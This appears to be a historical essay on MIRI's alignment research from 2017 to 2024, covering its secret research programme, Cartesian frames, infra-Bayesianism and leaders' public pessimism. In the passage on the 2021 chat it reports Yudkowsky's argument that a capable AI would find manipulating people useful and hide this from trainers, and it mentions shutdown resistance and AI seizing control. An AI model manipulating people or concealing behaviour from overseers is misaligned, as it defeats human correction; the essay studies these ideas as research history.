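In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo criticised an assumption that he thought lay behind agent foundations, which he called "realism about rationality". He explained it by asking whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and use it in simple laws, whereas fitness is a useful idea in biology but nobody can write a simple formula for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on too many details of the animal's body and surroundings.

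A realist in Ngo's sense expects intelligence to be like momentum, so it seems natural to them that there is one ideal decision theory, or an objectively correct degree of belief for a given body of evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo said that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to his scepticism about this way of thinking, though he did not say that all such ideas were false.

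Demski replied that his work did not depend on realism, and he did not believe that a true decision theory existed to be discovered. He was still confused about what people call "agency" and "rationality", thought safety research was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted, and considered mathematics a reasonable way to reduce it. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on agent foundations, defended something closer to the view Ngo had attacked. She argued that sciences like biology are messy largely because they describe the accidents of one planet's history, and that a general theory of intelligence could leave such accidents out.

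Demski's answer shows that someone can do this research without expecting a theory as exact as physics. But MIRI also wanted the theory to guide engineers, which requires it to be fairly precise. If the best theory of agents were as loose as the idea of fitness, it might make Demski much less confused but still not let a designer tell whether a particular system was safe.

### Failure or irrelevance?

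Outsiders' one complaint about failure was that MIRI had made little progress. But the reviewers were judging eighteen months of work by a small team, which is a very short time for failures to accumulate. Their doubts about relevance would have applied just as well in 2014, when MIRI published its agenda. Ngo's objection also concerned an assumption behind the programme rather than any particular failed result. Dewey came closest to arguing from failure. He thought a whole style of theory had failed to help with real systems, but that style included AIXI and was much older than MIRI's agenda.

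In 2017 a respected machine-learning researcher praised logical induction, which gave the foundation much better evidence that MIRI could do good technical work. If poor results had been the advisors' main objection, most of them should then have changed their minds. They remained sceptical, which suggests that they had never expected the theory to apply to the systems people were building.

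## MIRI's undisclosed research programme, 2017 to 2020

While outsiders questioned whether MIRI's theory applied to real machine-learning systems, its leaders began designing a different kind of system. The 2017 research directions were meant to give AI new foundations that people could understand, and they soon became MIRI's largest line of research. Most of this work is unpublished, so nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from annual reviews and appeals to donors, which describe MIRI's aims in much more detail than its results.

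### What MIRI was trying to build

In a December appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) argued that developers of advanced AI would have to know what problem each part of their system was working on and how the parts interacted. It expected most approaches to building advanced AI to produce systems that nobody could align afterwards without years of delay. MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers, mostly software engineers, over two years, and reminded donors that in an experiment "most things tried don't work".

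A year later Nate Soares gave the fullest public description. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015. He listed three themes:

1. They wanted new foundations for optimisation. Most machine learning relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. MIRI wanted a method that people could apply as widely, but that was transparent and easier to align from the start. It did not have to be faster or cheaper.
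2. They wanted to find parts of thinking that they could make very transparent, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI.
3. They wanted to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had so far put into a computer environment.

Soares explained his distrust of gradient descent by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who use birth control. He thought gradient descent could likewise produce a system that pursued something other than what its developers had trained it to do. He also thought an advanced system built on current principles would be too opaque for anyone to align.

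MIRI's programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "list of words". The compiler rejects a program whose types do not match, so it catches many mistakes before the program runs. Type theory, the logic behind such languages, can express much more detailed guarantees about what a program does. In 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer who wanted to make programming languages that were efficient and highly reliable.

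Soares published no technical details, but one question he hoped to answer was whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. He also warned that the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to Soares's account, one reader doubted that a better choice of model could achieve much, because he thought a program that recognises cats has to be very complicated whatever its foundations.

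### How it related to agent foundations

Soares described the new work as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles. He thought people who found logical inductors and functional decision theory boring would probably not like it either.

Both programmes aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a topic without talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides? The best mathematicians of 1700 could not think clearly about this, but a student today can, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor worked out the right concepts. MIRI hoped to do the same for words like "optimisation". Its agent foundations researchers mostly tried to do so by proving theorems, while engineers on the newer programme could also test their intuitions by building something.

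Agent foundations research continued in parallel, led by Scott Garrabrant. In its review of 2018, MIRI printed his predictions of the year's progress beside his verdicts on the published work, using a scale on which 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest. Research on how an agent can model a world that contains it scored 1 instead of the 3 he had predicted. Decision theory scored 2 instead of 3. Trust in successors scored 1 instead of 2, even though Sam Eisenstat had solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. The other two categories matched his predictions.

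These disappointing scores cover only the part of the agent foundations agenda that MIRI published. MIRI had kept more of its research internal than Garrabrant expected, and it warned readers not to use the scores to measure its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

The nondisclosure policy of November 2018 covered most of MIRI's research, so it affected both programmes. Results stayed internal unless MIRI decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

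Soares worried that a theory of alignable AI might also help people build dangerous AI sooner. He could not tell whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, keeps errors under control but does not speed anything up, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares conceded that the danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little influence on how people reached it. But he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

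Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. Some MIRI researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private. They would also spend less time writing papers and defending half-formed intuitions. Soares doubted outsiders would lose much, since he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their point.

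He listed five costs:

1. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were.
2. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's ideas.
3. MIRI would get less useful criticism from them.
4. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support.
5. Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

MIRI hoped to offset some of the first drawback, and Soares was not very worried about the second. He expected MIRI to face the other three in full. The fourth soon became visible. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) gives several possible explanations for a shortfall in donations, including that some donors disliked the policy or felt unable to judge unpublished work.

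Readers on LessWrong were divided. One thought the policy made sense for a group that only wanted to make research progress, but was a very bad way to build a field. Another pointed out that the people who would make the important breakthroughs might still be students, who prepared for such work by reading what MIRI published. A doctoral student feared he would spend his dissertation rediscovering MIRI's results. Someone else thought it might help to have several teams work independently, because they would be less likely to share a blind spot.

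### The statement of December 2020

In 2018 Soares wrote of the new directions that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later, MIRI (2020) quoted him as saying the project had "largely failed". By this he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares did not know why the programme had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried out the idea badly, that the subject might be too hard, or that the underlying theory might be wrong. He also said that MIRI had lost hope partly because the work was too slow. MIRI thought that alignment researchers had to finish before advanced AI arrived, and that a slow enough project was worth abandoning for one more likely to finish in time.

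He and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, and thought they might rescue the work by finding mistakes in how they had gone about it. Some staff tried this, while others turned to different experiments or left. MIRI had no replacement ready, and its leaders were no more hopeful about most of the alignment proposals they had seen elsewhere. In its newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

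Soares's statement described an attempt to build alignable AI without gradient descent, though people have sometimes read it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. MIRI listed its other research separately. When a reader later took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee corrected him, explaining that MIRI was cutting back the 2017 directions and still pursuing the work that had grown out of the 2014 agenda.

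The reader replied that by "agent foundations" he had meant any attempt to understand agency from first principles. In that broader sense he had a point, since MIRI was abandoning the approach its leaders had found most promising. The two programmes also shared some people and much of their outlook, so a flaw in the theory behind one could have mattered to the other. But a flawed theory was only one of the explanations Soares considered, and he did not say what the flaw might be.

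### Did secrecy hide the failure, or help to cause it?

A sceptic might suspect that MIRI kept the programme secret because it had nothing to show. Secrecy would have suited a failing project, since it spared MIRI from justifying its intuitions to outsiders, and Soares openly counted this as an advantage. Outsiders also had only MIRI's word that the work was going well, often in documents where MIRI asked for money or staff.

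However, the dates do not fit this suspicion well. When MIRI announced the policy, it was recruiting for the programme as fast as it could, and by the end of 2019 it had roughly doubled its research team. It called its 2018 progress steady and significant, though much slower than it would have liked. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. But he felt less confused each week, and described the kind of moment when three seemingly unrelated problems all turned out to need order theory, the mathematics of how things rank above or below one another. He expected exciting results reasonably soon.

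MIRI had also been cautious about publishing before it began the new programme. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had checked whether logical induction was dangerous before releasing it, although the theory involved no practical engineering, and had taken similar care with a theory of decisions. MIRI also announced the failure itself, when outsiders had no way of discovering it. This evidence makes deliberate concealment an unlikely reason for the policy, though it doesn't prove that the optimism of 2018 was justified or show when the leaders began to have private doubts.

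It is more plausible that secrecy contributed to the failure. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slowed it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He still thought that researchers should keep some work secret, mainly work on dangerous capabilities. Highly secret work had left him feeling rather burned out, partly because he could not see how it would do any good. People at MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough idea, but he never learned what that would be.

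Soares had foreseen the loss of outside criticism and still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. He relied on what researchers told him about the closed retreats, and Demski relied on his own experience, so neither had measured the policy's effect. The slow progress of 2019 and 2020 fits Demski's account better, but it would also fit a programme that was too difficult for anyone. Demski's experience was also mainly in agent foundations.

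The case for secrecy had also weakened by 2020. Soares had accepted in 2018 that publishing was less dangerous if advanced AI was near, and by 2020 he and Yudkowsky were giving up on the programme partly because they thought too little time was left.

### Cartesian frames

MIRI continued to publish some theory, and at the end of 2020 it named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. Both address difficulties that *Embedded Agency* describes for an agent that is part of its environment.

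Older models of agents start with a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats the boundary as one of many ways to divide up a situation. A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds has three parts, (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of actions open to the agent, *E* is the set of possible environment states, and the dot assigns a world *a* · *e* in *W* to each action *a* and state *e*.

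One of their examples is a driver choosing a road. The numbers stand for possible worlds and show how much she likes each one:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, the last row disappears. Garrabrant and his co-authors call the driver with fewer options a *subagent* of the original driver. They also count a member of a team as a subagent of the team, with the other members' choices belonging to that member's environment. One can treat a company as a single agent, or treat its sales department as the agent and the finance department as part of its environment. The same mathematics describes how an agent relates to its parts and to a later self that has made a commitment.

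Cartesian frames describe an agent's options but not how it should choose among them. Garrabrant and colleagues had not yet worked out how to fit probabilities over the environment into the theory, and without these they could not even say that an agent maximises expected utility. They also took as a basic assumption that an agent can choose freely among its actions, which sets the five-and-ten problem aside without solving it.

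### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented infra-Bayesianism in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The theory is meant to address the trouble Bayesian learners have when the true environment is not among their hypotheses.

A Bayesian hypothesis describes the environment completely, as a probability distribution over everything the learner might observe. Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to be a set of distributions. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every other bit is 0 and leave the remaining bits open, so the set contains every distribution that fits this description. A learner can find out that the description is correct even if the remaining bits are too complicated for it to predict.

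Such a hypothesis gives each plan a range of expected payoffs, and the agent judges the plan by the lowest. It imagines that an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, chooses the least favourable distribution in the set, and it picks the plan that does best against Murphy. If no such opponent exists, the agent will do at least as well as it expected.

It is hard to say how such an agent should learn from what it sees. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent looks at it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent does not know which of two worlds it is in. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

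After tails, the agent should say "tails", since this helps in the first world and does no harm in the second. The difficult case is what it should say after heads. Before the toss, its expected payoffs are:

| Answer after heads | First world | Second world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin lands heads and the agent then disregards the tails outcome it did not see, each answer yields 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

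Kosoy and Appel solve this by having the agent remember what it could have expected from the outcomes that did not happen. Each member of its set is now a pair (*m*, *b*). The first part, *m*, is like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1. The second part, *b*, is the expected payoff from the outcomes that the agent has ruled out. In the example, *m* gives heads a weight of one half, and *b* is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. If *B* is the set of pairs and *f* gives the payoff of each outcome, the value of *f* is

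E<sub>*B*</sub>(*f*) = min over (*m*, *b*) in *B* of [ *m*(*f*) + *b* ]

where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by *m*. (Strictly, the minimum is a greatest lower bound.) This gives the same numbers as the table, so the agent still says "tails" after it sees heads.

An *infradistribution* is essentially a set of such pairs that meets several technical conditions. One condition is that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1. After each observation, the agent rescales its set to restore this condition. An ordinary probability distribution corresponds to a single pair in which *b* is 0.

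Infra-Bayesian agents can also handle Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. Kosoy and Appel describe one world where the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box and another where it expects the agent to take both. They add an imaginary rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever proves the prediction wrong. The agent judges each choice by its worst case, which under this rule is always the world where the prediction is right. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. Unlike functional decision theory, this approach needs no graph of mathematical dependence, but someone still has to specify how the agent's surroundings respond to its policy.

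Some of these ideas were older. Statisticians had long studied sets of distributions under the name "imprecise probability", and Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule for learning in 1993. Kosoy and Appel combined such ideas with a theory of agents that learn by acting. Adam Shimi found their posts so dense that he wrote a plainer summary. Kosoy and Appel now recommend a newer introduction, *FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM*.

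Outsiders could check and extend infra-Bayesianism, unlike the 2017 programme. According to the bibliography of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy published part of the theory in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. MIRI partly funded *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which derives limits on how much an agent with infra-Bayesian beliefs can lose while it learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) continues this work with reinforcement learning agents.

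### Anomalies that outsiders cannot see

Kuhn could reconstruct the crisis over phlogiston because chemists had published their rival versions of the theory. Nobody can do this for MIRI's undisclosed work on the 2017 research directions. Only MIRI's programmers would know whether they repeatedly got results that their theory ruled out. The research team had about twenty members at the start of 2020. By Kuhn's estimate, a group of that size can have a crisis, and this one was small enough to have kept it private.

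The explanations Soares offered in 2020 would lead to different diagnoses. If MIRI carried out its idea badly, the fault lay with the researchers, whom Kuhn's normal scientists would suspect first. If the subject was too hard, MIRI had met a puzzle it could not solve. Only a flaw in the theory would suggest a crisis, and Soares still had some hope for the theory. His concern about the deadline does not help choose between these explanations.

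Secrecy also makes agent foundations harder to judge. Garrabrant's low scores for 2018 could mean that researchers were stuck, or that they had kept their better results private. By 2020 most of MIRI's other research was also undisclosed, and MIRI described its public work as unrepresentative of the whole. A count of the field's unsolved problems based on published papers may therefore be too high, since MIRI could have solved some of them privately. It may also miss failures that nobody wrote up.

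Demski gave the clearest public sign of doubt about the agent foundations framework itself. Around December 2018 he turned sharply against what he called the classical decision-theory mindset, which treats learning and choosing as separate problems. He also became more sceptical of updateless decision theory and began to approach the same questions through learning theory, as Kosoy did. In 2020 he saw a related shift in some recent agent foundations research, citing his own argument against the usual way of defining utility as an example.

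Well before ChatGPT, Demski changed his mind about the theory, not about the time left to finish it. This is better evidence of a crisis than anything in the 2020 statement. But one researcher's change of approach does not show that the field lost confidence, and he already had another way to study agents mathematically. He stayed in agent foundations, and by 2025 he and his co-authors were again using updateless decision theory to study when an agent can trust its successors.

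## From public pessimism to policy work, 2021 to 2024

While Demski was rethinking the theory, MIRI's leaders had no research plan they believed in. Yudkowsky and Soares had given up on their main programme in 2020 and spent much of the next two years publicly explaining why they expected humanity to fail at alignment. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, and in June it announced it was parting with its agent foundations team. If the theory had gone through a crisis, we would expect Yudkowsky and Soares, who had sponsored the team, to have said so during these years.

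### The discussions of late 2021

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from nearly all anonymous guests in an online chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less everything people can. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 11 November, alongside a series of debates. In one debate, about how hard alignment is, Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seemed very difficult, but he was not confident that people would have to solve that full version of the problem. In another, which MIRI (2021) published later that month, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would become powerful. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) ended the series in March.

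At the September chat, a guest asked how Yudkowsky would redirect alignment researchers if he were in charge of them. His first answer was "I don't know". He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim", and he blamed technical difficulty more than a lack of cooperation. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Whoever builds AGI first will have a lead of between three months and two years over the next group.
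2. To stop that next group from building a dangerous system, the first group needs an AGI that can do something drastic, such as designing tiny machines far beyond present technology.
3. People cannot check such designs for hidden dangers, so they must already have good reason to trust the AGI that produced them.
4. Nobody knows how to make so powerful a system trustworthy within two years.

This argument applies to every alignment method, and it depends on the time left as much as on the difficulty of alignment. When a guest defended the value of solving small problems, Yudkowsky suspected that the guest expected to have more time and thought alignment was easier than he did. He did not deny that small solutions add up over decades.

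He also explained why he distrusted the obvious method of training bad behaviour out of a system while it is still weak. Suppose programmers train a young AI to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts, then make it far more capable without further training. Yudkowsky expected the stronger system to work out from the rules of arithmetic that the answer is 4, because its general reasoning would carry over to new situations better than the special exception. Similarly, if programmers trained a system not to manipulate people in ways they can detect, a much smarter version could still work out that manipulation is useful and find ways to do it that nobody notices. By then its mistakes might be fatal, so the programmers could not correct it by further training. One guest replied that designers would probably catch such faults earlier, since a useful system would need deeper corrections.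 Yudkowsky answered that a system smart enough to see that manipulation is useful would also realise that it should hide it.

He was just as gloomy about the whole field. He thought most researchers chose projects they knew would succeed and produce a paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He considered Christiano one of the few people with fundamental ideas, but thought those ideas were all wrong. He believed Christopher Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was doing important work that would achieve far too little before AGI arrived.

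Yudkowsky judged agent foundations fairly favourably by comparison. He praised Armstrong's work on formalising the shutdown problem, which as far as he knew no one had managed to solve, and he named Taylor's quantilizer as one of several useful ideas from people who had worked at MIRI. But the research he said he might try himself was "a few stupid ideas" in machine learning, and he would have needed a trusted team who would keep the results private. This suggests he no longer saw agent foundations as the best use of his own time, though he had been working mainly on something else since 2017.

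Yudkowsky's exchange with Steve Omohundro reveals more about theory. Omohundro proposed computers that would run AI software only after checking a mathematical proof that it would stay within safe limits. Checking proofs takes little computation, and he cited a 500-line program that can rapidly verify about 38,000 theorems. Yudkowsky asked what theorem would show that the software was safe. Researchers can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but those errors are not what would make the network dangerous. Even if researchers replaced neural networks with something more readable, a proof about the system's own model of the world would guarantee safety only as far as that model matched reality.

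MIRI's theorists had hoped to guide the design of AI rather than prove theorems about finished neural networks. But Yudkowsky now expected AGI to come from systems whose parameters people could not interpret. He had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little design such systems needed to start generalising. If he was right, even a sound theory of ideal agents might arrive too late to influence what people built.

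One alignment researcher took parts of the transcript to mean that only MIRI's kind of logic could have solved alignment, and that everyone was doomed because it hadn't. A MIRI employee disagreed. He thought Yudkowsky's main point was that the whole field's work, including MIRI's, had made little difference compared with the size of the problem, and that ranking the approaches missed this.

### "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

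On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". The title was a joke, but he sincerely thought it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. He proposed that people still try to improve humanity's chances, however slightly.

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts the same. Going from 1:1000 to 1:500 is worth as much as going from 1:1 to 2:1, although it raises the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point. This gives people a reason to keep working when they expect to lose. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that "die with dignity" sounds depressing and would make at least some people less effective, even if he is right about the odds.

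In the post, Yudkowsky gave MIRI's own research one sentence, saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew that it hadn't. He was equally dismissive of Christiano's plans, which he called incredibly complicated, and of Olah's work at its current pace. He did not say whether MIRI had failed because its theory was wrong, it had too few people, or the problem was too hard for anyone.

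MIRI's staff did not all share his degree of pessimism. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, had surveyed people in the field about the chance that most of the future's value would be lost because AI did not do what its operators intended. Only five MIRI researchers answered, with estimates of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of the five saw at least a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome. Bensinger also explained that MIRI's researchers did not need Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval to choose a research direction.

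In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of things that could make alignment fail. He argued that people would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered. He did not claim that any of the difficulties was beyond human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He expected alignment to have simple, robust solutions, but thought people would build AGI before they found them. His example of a simple solution found late was the function that determines the output of each unit in a neural network. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is complicated and works badly in networks with many layers. Much later they found that they could replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged, which is simpler and works much better.

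Yudkowsky made one point directly about agent foundations, which concerned MIRI's failed attempt to solve the shutdown problem from its 2015 paper on corrigibility. He took the failure as evidence that corrigibility goes against the nature of any system that plans to achieve goals, and so as a warning to people working on neural networks too. He did not conclude that MIRI had used the wrong kind of mathematics.

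### Soares on the hard parts of the problem

Soares followed in July with "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge". He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point begin to work across many new subjects, but that whatever had kept it aligned would not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn" and thought it was the central difficulty. He reviewed a range of other people's proposals and argued that most did not address it. He thought some relied on the turn never happening, and others solved a problem that would arise only if the turn had already gone well.

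He was milder about theorists. He thought that Garrabrant and Kosoy, whom MIRI supported, had identified confusing and poorly understood aspects of thinking. He still had faith in the kind of questions that agent foundations researchers asked, though he had little hope that anyone would answer enough of them in time. He did not say that the whole approach was mistaken, which would have been a striking admission from its main defender in 2016 and 2017.

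A colleague reported in comments on LessWrong that both men felt their past alignment research had failed and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. The colleague did not distinguish between agent foundations and the 2017 research directions, which had been the two men's most recent main work. The colleague thought that trying to solve alignment directly was still the most useful thing anyone could do, and hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches.

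### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks in a post called "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI systems could well take control from humanity permanently, that such systems might exist soon, and that many alignment projects did not address the main difficulties. He disagreed mostly about how much people could learn beforehand.

He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he thought Yudkowsky often slid from this to the different claim that experiments and failures before that attempt can teach people nothing about alignment. Researchers can study weaker systems that deceive their trainers or exploit loopholes, and try out remedies, even if the critical attempt allows no second chance.

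Christiano also expected a smaller jump in AI capabilities. He thought that before any system could design machines to overpower humanity, other systems would have greatly sped up human research or become dangerous in more ordinary ways. Some of that research could be on alignment. He expected early systems to do research much as people do, by learning small tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large projects.

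He rejected the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares used to argue that training can produce unintended goals. Natural selection has no plan, whereas programmers can deliberately shape what they reward and test the results as they go. He thought animal breeding was closer to machine learning. A breeder can still end up with a badly behaved dog, so the danger would be smaller but would remain.

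Christiano's last main point was that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was. He thought Yudkowsky was confident that it was so hard largely because of Yudkowsky's own experience working on it. But Christiano argued that people had put very little total effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably have been unable to solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. By the same reasoning, MIRI's failures don't show whether its theory was wrong, since a small group can fail even with a good theory.

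The two sides also disagreed about what counted as evidence. In the discussion of the 2021 transcript, a machine-learning researcher said he had predicted that larger networks would cope worse with situations unlike those in their training. He turned out to be wrong, and felt he had learned something. Yudkowsky replied that neither result would have had any clear relevance to alignment as he saw it. He argued that AGI would by definition cope well with new situations, and he worried that its goals would not carry over to them.

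An example from these discussions shows why it was hard to agree even about successful research. Suppose a major theoretical advance lowers one person's estimate of the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, while it might lower Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both have roughly halved their odds of disaster, so they may agree about how good the research is. But the first person thinks it has saved the world in a tenth of possible futures, while Yudkowsky thinks it has hardly helped.

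### Doubt about one theory or about all of them

Yudkowsky's and Soares's texts all appeared before ChatGPT, so they cannot have been reactions to it. On the narrow dating, they are early enough to show that MIRI's leaders lost hope before the prosaic turn. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, in 2020, and Yudkowsky was already alarmed by how well simple systems improved with more computing power.

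However, Yudkowsky expected every approach to fail, including agent foundations, and he gave the same reasons for all of them: the problem was hard, time was short, and nobody would get a second try. Someone who believed that MIRI's theory was entirely sound could have agreed with him. His pessimism therefore differed from a loss of faith in one theory, such as when chemists in the early 1770s doubted phlogiston because it explained burning badly but did not doubt that chemists would eventually understand burning.

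A plausible objection is that the general pessimism began with failures in agent foundations. MIRI's researchers had spent years on the problems of trust in successors and the off switch, and Yudkowsky cited the off-switch problem as evidence in *AGI Ruin*. If they had solved both by 2020, he would presumably have been more hopeful about alignment in general. If the objection is right, those failures were part of the reason MIRI changed direction.

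It still would not be a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because Yudkowsky still trusted the theory enough to reason with it. The 2015 paper had suggested that researchers might have to give up utility maximisation to solve the shutdown problem. In the September chat, Yudkowsky instead used the problem to explain why training would fail to make a powerful system accept correction. He treated MIRI's negative result as applying to all goal-directed systems, including those built by people who had never read MIRI's work.

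Yudkowsky and Soares had moved their main effort away from agent foundations in 2017, while Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues carried on with it. By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to patrons of the theory than practitioners. Their turn to politics is therefore a poor match for Kuhn's view that some scientists leave science altogether because they cannot bear a crisis. Kuhn's test concerns the people who work on the puzzles, and the statements of these years contain very little from them.

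A reader of MIRI's next strategy statement offered a more Kuhnian diagnosis. He wrote that late nineteenth-century physicists were so sure something must be absolutely at rest that they searched for the ether for decades. Even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the ideas behind special relativity, never took the last step. He estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. He thought MIRI had mistaken the limits of its own concepts for the limits of what people could achieve. If he was right, agent foundations needed a crisis and had not had one, because its leaders blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than their own framework.

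### The strategy of January 2024

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive the previous October, announced a new strategy with three objectives (MIRI, 2024). MIRI would continue some research, explain its views to a broad audience, and try to get governments to agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. Policy and communications would probably take priority.

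Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful that the public and governments would listen. Until recently it had expected more from alignment research than from an international agreement, even though it thought researchers there and elsewhere had made little progress.

Yudkowsky had been sceptical of public campaigns. When a guest at the 2021 chat asked about making the public afraid of AI research, he replied that it might gain three months or two years while losing a great deal of goodwill. He feared that officials would respond by deciding that their own country had to build AGI first. In March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs in an article for *Time*, and people outside the field took it more seriously than he expected. According to Stewart, who edits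 MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

Warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, also encouraged MIRI, as did a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. When Bourgon attended a United States Senate forum on AI, the majority leader began by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was.

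Separately, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT in its first months, were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. Those staff became more worried that people could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas about algorithms. Bourgon counted the models as evidence about how soon AGI might arrive, though he noted that MIRI was already expecting AGI soon when they appeared. He did not say that they had contradicted any part of agent foundations.

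The footnotes show more disagreement than the main text. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the overall choice. She supported some policy work in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run. She wanted more experiments, and theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's agent-foundations experience and could help regulators write safety standards. She also expected MIRI to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading scientists and AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation.

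Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic than the official strategy. They thought people should not attempt technical alignment at all at humanity's present level of intelligence. They wanted to find ways to make people smarter first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those people. This judgment is harsher than "too little time" because it implies that today's researchers should not pursue agent foundations even during a long pause. But like "too little time", it applies to every kind of alignment research, and it is more a judgment of the researchers than of the theory.

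According to other footnotes, MIRI had kept the agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022, before the change, and had made no effort to expand it. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers about when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52. These estimates left very little time to solve the 2014 problems, though the problems were still relevant because Soares and Fallenstein had chosen ones that would matter however soon AI arrived.

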